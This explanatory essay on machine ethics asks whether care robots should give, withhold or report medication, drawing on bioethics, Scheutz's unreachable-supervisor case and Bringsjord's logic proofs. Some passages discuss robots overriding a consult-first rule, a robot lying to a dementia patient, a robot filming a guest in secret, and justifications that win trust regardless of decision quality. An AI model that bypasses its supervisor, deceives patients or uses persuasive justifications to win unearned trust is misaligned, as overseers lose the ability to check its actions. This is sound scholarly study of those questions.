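# Should a care robot give the medicine? How ethicists reason about robots that give, withhold and report medication

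## What a care robot decides when it handles medicine

A care robot helps a sick, disabled or elderly person with daily life or treatment. If it manages someone's medicines, it must be programmed to handle moral questions that nurses and relatives usually settle by judgement. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines take moral considerations into account when they act, have used medication as a test case since the mid-2000s, partly because doctors and philosophers already agree on much of its ethics.

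An ordinary case raises the questions. A woman is at home after a hip operation. Her doctor has prescribed codeine for pain as needed, which means that she or her carer can decide when she needs a dose, within fixed limits. She may take one tablet at a time, at least six hours apart. A robot keeps the tablets and a log. At four in the afternoon she asks for a tablet, and the log shows that she took the previous one at noon.

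Handing over the tablet eases her pain and does what she asked, but the dose is outside the doctor's limit and brings more drowsiness and, at worst, slowed breathing. Withholding it keeps to the prescription but leaves her in pain. Delay is a milder form of withholding, and it matters how the robot does it. If the robot tells her she can have the tablet at six, she can plan around the wait or ring the doctor herself. Stalling without giving a reason misleads her, and Gillon, in *Medical ethics* (1994), counts honesty with patients as part of respecting their autonomy.

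There is little downside to asking the woman whether her pain has changed and whether she has taken anything else. New pain after surgery can be a sign of a complication, which a painkiller may hide from a doctor. Reporting her request to the supervisor (the doctor, nurse or care worker who is responsible for the patient and whom the robot can contact) brings in someone with the authority to change the limit, but it also passes on something she told the robot. Gillon points out that patients who cannot count on confidentiality are less likely to disclose what their carers need to know. The woman may stop mentioning her pain if she learns that the robot reports every complaint to the clinic.

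The remaining option is persuasion, which ranges from kind words to blackmail. In *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks*, Wilson considers several responses to the reverse problem, in which a home robot called SAM has to remind a distressed patient, Patty, to take medicine she does not want. SAM could exploit her attachment to it by crying or threatening to shut down, but Wilson rejects this as emotional manipulation. It could administer the drug itself, which gets the task done but may amount to battery if she resists. It could also reason with her, or listen and show concern for her anxiety. Neither of these gentler approaches is likely to get her to take the medicine on time, but Wilson expects them to build trust that helps on later days.

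### What machines do with medicines today

Much of this is still hypothetical. The automatic dispensers that people had at home in 2025 and 2026 are essentially locked boxes with a clock. A pharmacist, nurse or relative loads the doses, and the machine releases each one at a programmed time and sounds an alarm. Many models alert a carer if nobody collects the dose, and some release an as-needed tablet on request, up to a programmed limit. A dispenser therefore gives, withholds and reports, but the person who set it up decided when it does each.

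Care robots that can hold a conversation mostly don't handle medicine. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) reviews care robots that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. Most of these robots are humanoids or tabletop machines that chat, coach, run cognitive tests or summarize a patient's account of symptoms for a clinician. Fewer give physical help, such as feeding, and those that do are limited to a narrow set of commands. A common safeguard is to instruct the model not to give medical advice. Few studies report how a caregiver should step in when the system is uncertain.

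The closest real example of the robot in the scene is a research demonstration. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, describe programming Nao, a humanoid robot, to find a patient, bring the medicine, give reminders and e-mail a supervisor when necessary. Nao chose among only a few actions, using estimates of harm and benefit that the supervisor, typically a physician, had entered beforehand. Robots that judge for themselves whether a patient in pain may have a tablet early exist so far only in thought experiments, but the parts to build one are available. A language model can interpret the woman's request, and a dispenser connected to it can release the tablet.

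### Four principles without a ranking

Writers on these cases usually start from the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published in 1979 in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Respect for autonomy is the duty to let competent patients decide about their own bodies and treatment. Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good, and nonmaleficence is the duty to avoid or prevent harm to the patient. Justice is fairness, above all in who gets help when there is not enough for everyone. Justice hardly matters in a home with one patient, but a robot in a care home has to choose whom to help first when two residents call at once.

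Sources differ on whether preventing harm counts as doing good. McCormick, in *Principles of Bioethics*, classes active steps to prevent and remove harm as beneficence, whereas the Andersons' robot treats preventing harm as nonmaleficence. Relieving the woman's pain could go under either heading. The choice is only a matter of labelling for a human carer, but it can change the result for a program that scores each duty separately.

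None of the principles routinely outranks the others. McCormick illustrates how to weigh them with the example of an infected appendix. Surgery and anaesthesia carry a small risk for the patient, but a ruptured appendix carries a far larger one, so the surgeon operates. A grave harm counts for less if it is unlikely. The patient's own idea of a benefit also matters. Gillon gives the example of a mastectomy, which one woman with breast cancer may see as clearly worthwhile and another as a loss that a longer life would not make up for. Patients recovering from a hip operation likewise differ in how much grogginess they will accept for pain relief, and a robot cannot tell from the prescription what a patient prefers.

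Philosophers call duties of this kind prima facie duties, meaning that each one binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) treats the idea as the most innovative part of the British philosopher's moral theory. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross considered a person who breaks a promise in order to relieve someone's distress. On his account, the person need not have calculated that breaking it produces more good, because relieving distress is "more of a duty" in those circumstances. If keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, Ross would keep the promise. His full list has seven duties: fidelity to promises, reparation for wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, nonmaleficence and self-improvement. Fidelity could easily apply here too, for example if the robot had wrongly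 told the woman at noon that she could have another tablet at four.

Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger. He left that to intuition, and Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that a person can then rationalise almost anything by calling the convenient duty the stronger one. The four principles also lack such a procedure. Gillon concedes this openly, remarking that it disappoints people who expect an algorithm or a computer to produce the answer once they have entered the facts. Machine ethics needs something close to that algorithm, because a doctor can weigh four duties using judgement, but software cannot select an action without a way of comparing them. The robot's builder has to supply that method, and much of the disagreement in this field is about where it should come from.

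### When a choice is the patient's own

Respecting a patient's autonomy is harder when a request or refusal doesn't express a considered decision. Anderson and colleagues use three conditions for a fully autonomous decision about health care. The patient must understand their medical situation well enough, including what is likely to happen without treatment. They must be sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money. They must also be sufficiently free of inner constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, and irrational fears or values that will probably change over time.

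The third condition is hard to apply to painkillers. The woman is asking because she is in pain, which is a good reason, but pain is also on the list of things that can make a decision less than fully autonomous. So are the effects of the codeine she took at noon. A robot that applied the condition strictly could discount every request for pain relief from anyone who needed it. The condition depends mostly on what "sufficiently" means, and it is hard to see how a designer could replace that word with a threshold that suits every patient.

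Full autonomy also requires more than competence. A competent patient can understand, weigh and communicate a decision about treatment, but may still make that decision while frightened or misinformed. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, tells them in *Decision making and consent* that they must not infer a lack of capacity from a choice they consider unwise. If a decision seems out of character, they may check that the patient has understood, and if understanding is in doubt, they should offer more help with the information. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. A shortfall in autonomy is a reason to talk further with the patient, but a poor reason for paternalism in its stronger form. McCormick finds overriding a choice most clearly justified when a patient is at immediate risk of suicide, because the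 patient's judgement is compromised at that moment.

A person's capacity also varies with the decision. In Gillon's example, a young child or a severely mentally impaired adult may not be autonomous enough to refuse an operation but may be quite able to choose what to eat or wear. A robot with a single setting for whether a person is competent would misjudge their capacity for one of those decisions.

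### Refusing a drug and asking for one

The cases that ethicists pose for care robots involve either refusals or requests, and the principle of autonomy gives different results for each. A competent patient's refusal of treatment normally settles the matter. For example, a Jehovah's Witness who understands that she may bleed to death can decline a transfusion, and the physician has to accept her decision. A request for a drug gives the carer a reason to help, sometimes a strong one, but does not by itself oblige the carer to supply it. In *Ethics round table*, Wilkinson and Turnham describe this as the standard distinction between negative autonomy, the right to refuse, and positive autonomy, which does not include a right to demand.

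The Court of Appeal's decision in *R (On the Application of JJ) v Spectrum Community Health CIC* (2023) shows how far this goes in English law. JJ was a prisoner with no teeth who was paralysed in all four limbs. He could push a button with one finger, and carers fed him as he lay on his back. He wanted boiled sweets, biscuits and crisps. A speech and language therapist found a high risk of choking and recommended soft food only, and the prison's health provider stopped giving him anything else. Both sides agreed that he had the mental capacity to decide, and he said that he accepted the risk.

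The Court of Appeal ruled against JJ. It held that food is part of treatment or care for a patient who cannot feed himself. A patient may choose any treatment on offer, including the one the clinician thinks least suitable, and may refuse them all, even for irrational reasons or for none. This is a lower bar than the three conditions of full autonomy. But a patient cannot compel a clinician to provide something the clinician has concluded is not clinically indicated. JJ's barrister cited an earlier case in which a patient won the right to have her ventilator switched off although her doctors were reluctant. The court answered that she had been refusing a continuing intrusion into her body, whereas JJ was asking for something to be put into his.

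Not all the reasons for the rule apply to a machine. Cave (2019), in *Selecting Treatment Options and Choosing Between them*, lists the usual ones: clinicians have specialised knowledge, patients need to trust that advice rests on judgement rather than compliance, treatment on demand can expose people to harm and waste resources, and staff suffer moral distress when made to act against their professional obligations. The risk of harm is the same whoever hands over the tablet. Specialised knowledge is a weaker reason for a robot to refuse, unless the refusal is based on a clinician's judgement, and moral distress is presumably no reason. JJ's carers also risked prosecution if he choked, which a robot does not, though the people who deploy it might.

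Treating refusals and requests differently is open to a philosophical objection. If a patient's refusal prevails because their autonomy outweighs their well-being, autonomy should also outweigh well-being when they ask for something risky. A doctor's opinion that a treatment is too harmful should then not be enough to deny it. The usual reply is that leaving someone alone is different from doing something to them, and that a right against interference does not include a right to another person's services. That reply seems strong when a carer must put the sweet in the patient's mouth, but it is weaker when a robot controls access to a patient's own medicine cabinet, because the robot is arguably what prevents her from taking the medicine. Wilkinson and Turnham add that requests and refusals are hard to separate in practice, since a request often comes with a refusal of something else. A woman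 who turns down the milder painkiller and asks for codeine, for example, is doing both.

The as-needed prescription changes her position again. At four o'clock she is asking for a dose that her doctor has not offered, and the robot may decline, as a nurse might. When she makes the same request at six, she is accepting a dose the doctor has already offered, and a robot that withheld the tablet would be overriding her. Even at four, declining should not end the conversation. Under GMC guidance, doctors should explore why a patient wants a treatment they think unsuitable and, if they still will not provide it, explain why and discuss other options, including a second opinion.

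### Dispensers and reasoning robots

A locked dispenser would get both answers right if someone had programmed the six-hour limit, even though it has no representation of autonomy or harm. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, distinguishes four classes of agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and a simple pill dispenser with a timer also qualifies. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that limits daily withdrawals or a dispenser that locks between doses. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and reasons with them, so it can work out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. The robot in the scene would qualify if it compared the woman's pain, the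 danger of an early dose and her right to decide, and acted on the result. Moor reserves the fourth class, full ethical agents, for beings with consciousness, intentionality and free will, such as normal adult humans.

These classes overlap. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. As designers add a rule to the dispenser for severe pain, another for a patient who has eaten nothing, and a third for deciding between the two, the list of rules at some point becomes a crude form of moral reasoning.

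Moor classes Isaac Asimov's fictional robots as explicit ethical agents, but their first two laws do not settle whether to give the woman her tablet early. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. An early tablet may injure her, and withholding it leaves her in pain. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, but it does not rank her order against her doctor's.

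Being good at such decisions would not by itself entitle a robot to make them. Moor gives the example of a robot that is competent to choose a woman's next meal, when she would justifiably prefer to choose for herself. Some critics go further and say care robots should make no moral decisions at all. Moor thinks the answer depends on the situation, and that it may be right to give robots the task where the people who would otherwise decide are too biased or incompetent to be fair or efficient. He had in mind disaster relief, where a robot might allocate supplies better than a failing human effort. The case for letting a robot decide is much less obvious when it is caring for one patient in a bedroom and can reach someone by telephone.

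## A patient in pain asks for medication and the supervisor cannot be reached

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, imagines a case in which a care robot can't reach anyone. The robot looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It cooks, feeds the patient, makes sure the patient takes the required medicine, and alerts a remote supervisor if the patient's health gets worse. It must consult that supervisor before it gives any medication. Its overall goal is to provide the best possible care and keep the patient's pain as low as possible.

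One morning, after a very bad night, the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot notices the patient's expression and offers to help find a more comfortable position in bed. The patient asks for pain medication instead. The robot tries repeatedly to contact the supervisor, but the wireless connection is down. Scheutz stipulates that the robot knows the drug is appropriate here and has no medical side effects. Giving it would break the rule that the robot must consult the supervisor first, but refusing would leave the patient in needless pain.

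The woman who wanted her codeine two hours early was asking for a dose outside her doctor's limit, whereas Scheutz's patient is asking for something harmless. The robot's only reason to refuse is its duty to ask its supervisor first.

Scheutz thinks such situations will be common, because almost any everyday decision can turn into a moral one. In his most mundane example, a robot vacuum cleaner starts up while a cat is sitting on it, and the cat leaps off in fright and sprains an ankle. Engineers build in precautions against the harms they foresee, but they cannot foresee everything that happens in a home. He therefore asks what it would take to repair a robot's decision-making, starting with the easiest repairs.

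### Patching the decision rule

Suppose the software contains a simple rule: in situation S, do action A. Scheutz discusses repairs to such a rule in general terms. In the medication case, S is a patient in pain asking for a painkiller when the supervisor cannot be reached, and A is giving it to the patient.

The simplest fix is to give the robot a list of forbidden actions to check before it acts. If the designers put "giving medication without consulting" on the list, the robot will no longer do it. It may then do nothing and wait for the situation to change. Waiting is sometimes acceptable, but here it leaves the patient in agony.

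The designers can respond by forbidding inaction too. The robot must then do something else, but what it does may not be useful or even decent. It could satisfy the rule by vacuuming the hall or, if the designers haven't forbidden lying, by falsely telling the patient that the tablets have run out.

A better rule has the robot choose the best action that is both possible and permitted, so it would adjust the pillows rather than vacuum the hall. The rule fails when no possible action is permitted. If the designers have forbidden both giving unapproved medication and leaving severe pain untreated, and adjusting the pillows doesn't treat severe pain, then every option is forbidden. The rule selects no action, so the robot does nothing, even though that is forbidden too.

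As a stopgap, the robot could choose the action with the highest utility, meaning the highest score on the scale it uses for ordinary decisions. Scheutz objects that an ordinary scale, which might count battery charge and finished chores, may not reflect how bad different wrongs are. He also cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights trump utility. On that view, some acts, such as killing a person, should never be among the options compared, however well they score.

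The last and most ambitious repair is a moral utility function, which would score each action by its benefits and harms, including harms that arrive later. The robot would then choose the action with the best score. Scheutz finds several faults with this approach. The robot may not know how much an hour of this pain matters to this patient. Finding out more can also do harm, because a robot that leaves the bedroom to look for a better signal leaves an immobile patient alone. The calculation may also take longer than the emergency allows.

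His most interesting objection is that the moral utility function mixes moral considerations with ordinary ones such as energy use. A robot that finds a badly wounded person can either carry them to hospital or call for help and wait. If carrying them uses a lot of energy, the total may favour waiting, although energy use should not decide such a matter. The designers could give energy less weight when a life is at stake. But then the robot has to recognise how serious the situation is before it can set the weights, and the moral utility function was meant to determine that seriousness.

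A project from Scheutz's own university comes close to this last repair. Wilson, whose medication robot SAM appeared earlier, has the robot simulate the future states that an action would lead to and add up their utilities. The software then adjusts the utilities with two multipliers. One makes a harm count for more when the robot uses it as a means to its goal, and the other reflects empathy with the person affected. Separate constraints block some actions whatever their score. The adjusted scores correlated highly with people's judgements in trolley problems, where someone must either let a runaway trolley kill five people or kill one person instead. The designer still has to supply the initial utilities.

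### Explicit norms and the ability to justify breaking one

More fundamentally, Scheutz argues that people would still disagree about some dilemmas even if engineers solved all these technical problems. He writes that simple rule-based and utility-based approaches are "doomed to fail" in such cases because the numbers they need won't be available in time.

According to Scheutz, whether a human carer in the robot's place handed over the drug would probably depend on how severe the pain was, how much empathy the carer felt, whether the carer was willing to ignore strict orders, and whether they could justify the breach to the supervisor afterwards. He therefore concludes that robots need explicit representations of obligations, norms and values, and the ability to reason about them and explain why they broke one. That would make the robot an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense.

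If a robot has only a list of forbidden actions, each action is either available or blocked. A robot that represents "consult the supervisor before giving medication" as an explicit obligation can detect that it is about to break it, record why, and report the breach when the connection returns. It could also represent the obligation's purpose, which is presumably to protect the patient from a harmful dose, and infer that this purpose does not apply to a harmless drug.

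Scheutz acknowledges that this is a research programme and does not say whether the robot should give the painkiller. He says it is still unclear what human moral competence consists of, and his open questions include how to choose the best action when every option is impermissible. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, began to address the first problem by dividing moral competence into four components, beginning with a system of norms and the language needed to communicate about them.

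The case is an odd basis for the conclusion, however. If the robot knows that the drug is harmless, a simple utility calculation favors giving it, because the patient gets hours of relief and the only objection is that a rule is broken. A designer would have to give breaking the rule a large negative value in itself to get a different answer. There is some justification for this, since supervisors need to be able to rely on the robot to ask. But that seems a weak reason to leave someone in excruciating pain, and most people would probably hand over the tablet.

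Scheutz stipulated away the doubt that makes the real decision hard. Clinicians require carers to consult because carers are sometimes confident and wrong. The patient may have taken something that is not in the log, their kidneys may be clearing the drug more slowly than last month, or the pain may have a new cause. A consultation rule that applied only when the robot detected its own uncertainty would not protect against mistakes it failed to detect.

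### How much risk is worth four hours of relief

A calculation can include this doubt. Suppose that the connection will be down for four hours and that one dose would relieve the pain for that long. Suppose also that there is some probability p of a serious reaction, such as dangerously slowed breathing, and that the designers treat such a reaction as being as bad as 2,000 hours of this pain. These figures, like the others in the example, are invented. Giving the tablet saves four hours of pain and costs 2,000 × p hours on average. The two sides balance when

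p = 4 / 2,000 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

The robot should give the tablet if the risk is below that threshold and otherwise wait. The threshold also depends on how long the outage lasts. If the connection will be back in half an hour, giving the tablet now saves only half an hour of pain, and the threshold drops to 1 in 4,000.

Now suppose that the robot's records put the risk at 1 in 10,000, comfortably below the threshold for a four-hour wait. On 1 occasion in 100, though, the records are wrong, perhaps because a visiting daughter gave her father two tablets at dawn and told nobody. On those occasions the risk is 1 in 5. The overall risk is

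0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0021,

which is slightly more than 1 in 500, so the robot should wait. The drug's ordinary risk contributes only about a twentieth of that total. Nearly all the rest comes from the chance that the robot is mistaken about what it thinks it knows.

Asking the patient what else they have taken reduces that chance. If their answers reveal half of the errors in the records, the remaining risk is about 1 in 900, and giving the tablet is again the better choice.

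The value of waiting for approval depends on how many dangerous doses the supervisor would catch, and a supervisor who approves every request mostly adds delay. So far the example has assumed that the supervisor would catch them all. If the supervisor would catch only one in ten and approve the rest, waiting prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, and by the same arithmetic the threshold rises to 1 in 50.

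Scheutz could fairly reply that the figure of 2,000 hours is arbitrary. With 200 hours the threshold for a four-hour outage would be 1 in 50, and with 20,000 it would be 1 in 5,000. Wilson's multiplier doesn't help much. Doubling the weight of the patient's pain out of empathy doubles the threshold, but a sensible robot would also double the weight it gives to a patient who stops breathing, and the two multipliers would cancel. The calculation therefore depends on a moral judgement made outside it, but a rough one is enough. On any of these figures, a risk of one in a million is worth taking for four hours of relief and a risk of one in ten is not. The choice of figure matters only for risks in between. To that extent Scheutz is too pessimistic about utility, although he is right that somebody has to choose the numbers and take responsibility for them.

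### Settling the matter before the connection fails

A ward nurse might also find it strange that nobody planned for a lost connection. The doctor could have written an as-needed prescription, like the one for the woman's codeine, and added a daily maximum and the kind of pain it was for. The robot could then have handed over the tablet without breaking any rule.

The robot could also carry a mobile connection as well as the home wireless, and a list of contacts to try next, such as a second clinician, an out-of-hours line, a neighbour with a key and the ambulance service. The supervisor could leave instructions for outages, such as allowing the robot to give one dose without approval and requiring it to report the dose as soon as the connection returns. Doctors already plan this way for people dying at home. In the United Kingdom they often prescribe injectable drugs for pain and breathlessness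 before the patient needs them, and the family keeps the drugs in the house for a visiting nurse to give.

Hospitals also have a machine that can withhold painkillers from a patient who asks for them. A patient-controlled analgesia pump holds an opioid such as morphine and feeds a small dose into a vein when the patient presses a button. After each dose, pressing the button delivers no drug until a lockout interval has passed. A common setting for morphine is 1 milligram per dose with a five-minute lockout, which limits the patient to 12 milligrams an hour. Many pumps also cap the total over a longer period. The pump records the presses that produced no dose, and a nurse who finds a long run of them can tell that the setting may be too low.

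Such a pump withholds requested doses from people in severe pain many times a day without human review. Like the locked dispenser, it is a successful example of what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent.

The button helps prevent overdose because opioids usually make people drowsy before they slow breathing dangerously, and a drowsy patient stops pressing. This protection fails if a relative presses the button while the patient sleeps, so hospitals tell families not to press it. A care robot could keep the protection by giving a dose only when the patient asks for one. But Scheutz's robot also reads pain from the patient's face, and if it gave an opioid because of a grimace, it would bypass the protection just as a relative pressing the button does.

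An analgesia pump can't make difficult decisions, yet patients are better off with it than without it, which is a problem for one argument in favour of moral robots. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University who works with Scheutz, told Stacey (2014), in *Right from Wrong*, that keeping robots amoral would be unethical. He asks people who find moral robots unnerving to consider the alternative, a robot that looks after their ailing mother and can't make a difficult decision such as giving urgent pain relief when the doctor is out of reach. Malle's argument is stronger for a robot that feeds, lifts, talks to and medicates the same person all day, because nobody can set a lockout interval for everything it does.

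### What a prescription leaves open

Malle's version is harder than Scheutz's. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), he asks what a robot nurse should do when a cancer patient begs for more morphine and the supervising doctor is not available. He does not stipulate that the drug is harmless, and the word "more" suggests that the patient has already had some. The patient may well have received the earlier doses under an as-needed prescription and now reached its limit. If the doctor had set a higher limit, the same question would have come up later, at a more dangerous dose.

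Setting a dose limit is a moral judgement, because a doctor who caps morphine accepts some pain to avoid some risk. It seems right for a clinician to make that trade-off, since clinicians know the drug and can be held to account. But the doctor sets the limit in advance, based on the previous day's pain, and the robot is the one with the patient at four in the morning.

The robot must also judge whether the prescription applies. If it covers pain from a healing hip and the patient reports chest pain, the robot should call an ambulance. Unlike a pump, a robot that takes spoken requests has to tell one pain from another, and patients describe pain vaguely, especially when it is bad.

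A prescription also doesn't specify how the robot should refuse. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, argue that robots that take spoken commands must be able to reject harmful ones, and that how they phrase the rejection matters. "I am not authorised to do that" is accurate but leaves the patient with nothing to do. The robot could instead say that the doctor isn't answering and that it will try again every five minutes.

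Malle proposes that robots learn norms much as children do, by observing how strongly people react when someone breaks a rule and by being taught rules directly. Few households would put up with a robot observing them for years, so he suggests using examples from film and television, with people helping the robot to categorise what it sees. A robot might learn from hospital dramas when people forgive a nurse for ignoring an order, but it is less likely to learn the safe limit for a dose of morphine from them.

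### How people judge a robot that breaks a rule and explains why

If a robot breaks the consultation rule, Scheutz expects its justification to matter. Psychologists distinguish justifications from explanations. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) describes a justification as invoking a norm strong enough to override the one the agent broke. "The supervisor did not answer" only explains why the robot acted alone. To justify acting alone, the robot could say, "You were in severe pain, and relieving it mattered more than waiting for approval."

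*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* provides the largest body of evidence, with three experiments totaling 3,596 participants. After a robot broke a norm, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored its perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did. Justifications worked even on people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for the particular act but credit it with the ability to make trustworthy decisions in general.

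That result is encouraging for Scheutz, but also a little worrying. A family that thinks the robot was wrong to give the morphine may keep trusting it because it explained its reasons well. Whether the robot deserves that trust depends on how good its decisions are, and a fluent justification is weak evidence that they are good.

Scheutz's laboratory has built software that produces justifications of this kind. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but can afford only one. It has a rule to bring back everything its owner wants and a stronger rule against stealing, so it buys the glasses and leaves the watch. When someone asks why it didn't bring both, the software works out that this would have required shoplifting and replies that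 the robot would have broken a more important rule. If asked further, it states which rule and what the robot would have done to break it.

The researchers showed transcripts of such conversations to 89 people online, who rated them on five-point scales. They compared the full explanations with two other versions, one that only mentioned more important rules and one that gave the same content in stilted, half-logical language. The full explanations gave people a better understanding of how the robot made decisions than either alternative did. People also trusted the robot more with the full explanations than with the stilted ones (p = .004). Trust was higher than with the vaguer version too, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .060), so it remains uncertain how much the extra detail adds to trust.

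This software gives each rule a priority and a weight. The robot can trade off rules of equal priority by their weights, but it won't break a higher-priority rule for any gain on a lower one. If "consult first" ranks above "relieve pain", the robot will leave the patient in pain for as long as the outage lasts, though it will clearly explain why. If the two rank equally, the designer must set weights that determine how many hours of pain would justify breaking the consultation rule once. Making the rules explicit therefore doesn't settle this choice, but it lets other people inspect it. The software also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain, so it can't account for the small chance of serious harm that makes the consultation rule worth having.

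The experiment by Rosero and colleagues is closer to Scheutz's in setting. They gave each of 498 participants one of three stories about a robot that deceives someone. In one, a medical robot lives with Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, who asks when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago. Ignoring her won't work, and the robot can't feasibly call her doctor about every question, so it tells her that he will be home soon. Participants generally approved of this lie. They approved least of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest in a holiday home. Maria's robot didn't justify its lie, and the researchers asked participants to do so afterwards. People apparently accept some breaches without an explanation if they can see whom the breach protects. But the lie carried no risk of an overdose, and nobody had ordered the robot to check with the doctor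 first.

People may also judge the robot harshly for keeping to the rule. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 participants, who expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed robots more than humans for failing to do so. If that pattern held in medicine, a robot that stood by while a patient suffered would get more blame than a nurse who did the same, but it may not hold. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018) describes a study in which 30 students discussed four dilemmas with a talking robot head that an experimenter secretly controlled. In one, a robot babysitter looks after a child who wants to watch a film that the absent parent has forbidden. Across the four dilemmas, the students put the most blame on robots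 that acted on utilitarian grounds, doing whatever produced the most good overall, and this was clearest in the everyday dilemmas. The sample is small, and wanting to see a film is much less serious than needing pain relief, but in both cases the authority is absent and someone in the room wants something the authority has not approved.

The robot's appearance may also matter. Wächter and Lindner describe another study by Malle in which people blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for failing to divert a runaway train than for diverting it. They blamed a humanoid robot, like a human, more for diverting it. On that evidence, people might judge a dispenser on wheels and a robot with a face differently for giving the same tablet.

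Scheutz cites earlier work from his laboratory as evidence that people accept a robot's disobedience if the robot justifies it. One of those studies, *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (Schermerhorn and Scheutz, 2009), found that people working with a robot accepted its independent decisions when it acted in the team's interest, and saw it more as a member of the team. A health care supervisor, unlike a teammate, has to answer for the patient. Care workers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) insisted that responsibility for decisions affecting patients' health should always stay with caregivers, and asked who is liable when a robot delivers the wrong medication.

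A nurse who is about to ignore an order knows that she will have to defend herself the next day and could lose her job, which probably stops many bad decisions before they happen. A robot has no job to lose, so having to justify its actions can restrain it only through other people. The supervisor has to receive the report soon after the connection returns, check it against the patient's condition, and be able to withdraw the robot's permission to act alone.

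## Hospital robots bound by rules that a computer can check

A supervisor who reads the robot's report learns about a dose only after the patient has had it. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) wanted a guarantee before the robot acts. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, they propose that a robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible under an ethical code that humans have chosen. "Logicist" means based on formal logic.

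Their main reason is trust, since a robot may behave well in a thousand tests and still go wrong in the next case. A proof covers every case that satisfies its premises, including cases nobody thought to test. The method doesn't depend on any particular moral theory, and a hospital could mix theories. Bringsjord and colleagues suggest, for example, a utilitarian approach to painkiller doses alongside strict duties about mercy killing.

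### Two patients in intensive care

The example is set in an imagined hospital in 2020, where two robots work overnight in intensive care. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and the staff expect to wean her off it as she regains strength. Robot R2 looks after a patient in fair condition but in extreme pain that only a very expensive drug can control.

Each robot could take one questionable action. R1 could switch off the life support without human authorization, to provide organs for five people who will otherwise soon die. R2 could delay the painkiller to save money for a hospital that is short of funds. Unlike the early codeine tablet, this drug poses no stated danger to the patient. The reason for withholding it is to save resources, which is a matter of justice, a principle that hardly mattered in the home with one patient.

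Four ethical codes are candidates for governing the robots:

| Code | Life support (R1) | Painkiller (R2) |
|---|---|---|
| J | must switch it off | no rule |
| J* | must switch it off | must delay it |
| O | no rule | must not delay it |
| O* | must not switch it off | must not delay it |

Bringsjord and colleagues describe J as a very harsh utilitarian code and O as closer to common sense. They also rank the outcomes. It is best if neither action happens, bad if only the painkiller is delayed, worse if only the life support is switched off, and worst if both happen.

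### From a code to a proof

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. It adds an operator to ordinary logic, written here as Ought(p), which means that p ought to be the case. The other moral categories follow from it:

Forbidden(p) = Ought(not p)

Permitted(p) = not Ought(not p)

An axiom of standard deontic logic rules out contradictory duties: if Ought(p), then not Ought(not p). Ought(p) means that p is obligatory, so it happens in every possible version of the night in which everyone meets all their obligations. An action is permitted if it happens in at least one of those versions.

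Code O becomes "if O, then Ought(not delay)". Code O* becomes "if O*, then O" and "if O*, then Ought(not switch off)". A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, checks whether O* allows R2 to withhold the drug. It assumes O*, derives O, and from O derives Ought(not delay), which by definition means that withholding the drug is forbidden. Under J*, it derives Ought(delay), so withholding the drug is required. The axiom then gives "not Ought(not delay)", so withholding it is also permitted.

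Bringsjord and colleagues used a richer logic, which can express that a particular agent ought to see to something. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, rebuilt the example in standard deontic logic and gave it to a prover called Hyper. They asked whether O* guarantees the best outcome. Hyper works by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction:

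1. Suppose that O* is in force and that the best outcome fails to happen on some acceptable night.
2. O* forbids switching off the life support, so on that night R1 leaves it on.
3. O* includes O, which forbids delay, so R2 delivers the painkiller on time.
4. The best outcome is, by definition, what happens when the life support stays on and the painkiller is on time. It therefore does happen, which contradicts the first step.

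Hyper took about 2.6 seconds. The same test fails for O alone, because only O* protects both patients. O protects the patient in pain, but it allows an outcome in which R2 delivers the drug while R1 switches off the other patient's life support.

J is more awkward because it has no rule about the painkiller. The prover can't show that delaying the drug is forbidden or that it is permitted, and the same is true of delivering it on time. A robot that needs a proof before it acts therefore has no authority to do either. Bringsjord and colleagues have the robot stop and consult humans. This is a reasonable fallback in a staffed hospital, although stopping also delays the painkiller. In Scheutz's case, the robot would have nobody to consult.

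### What the guarantee covers

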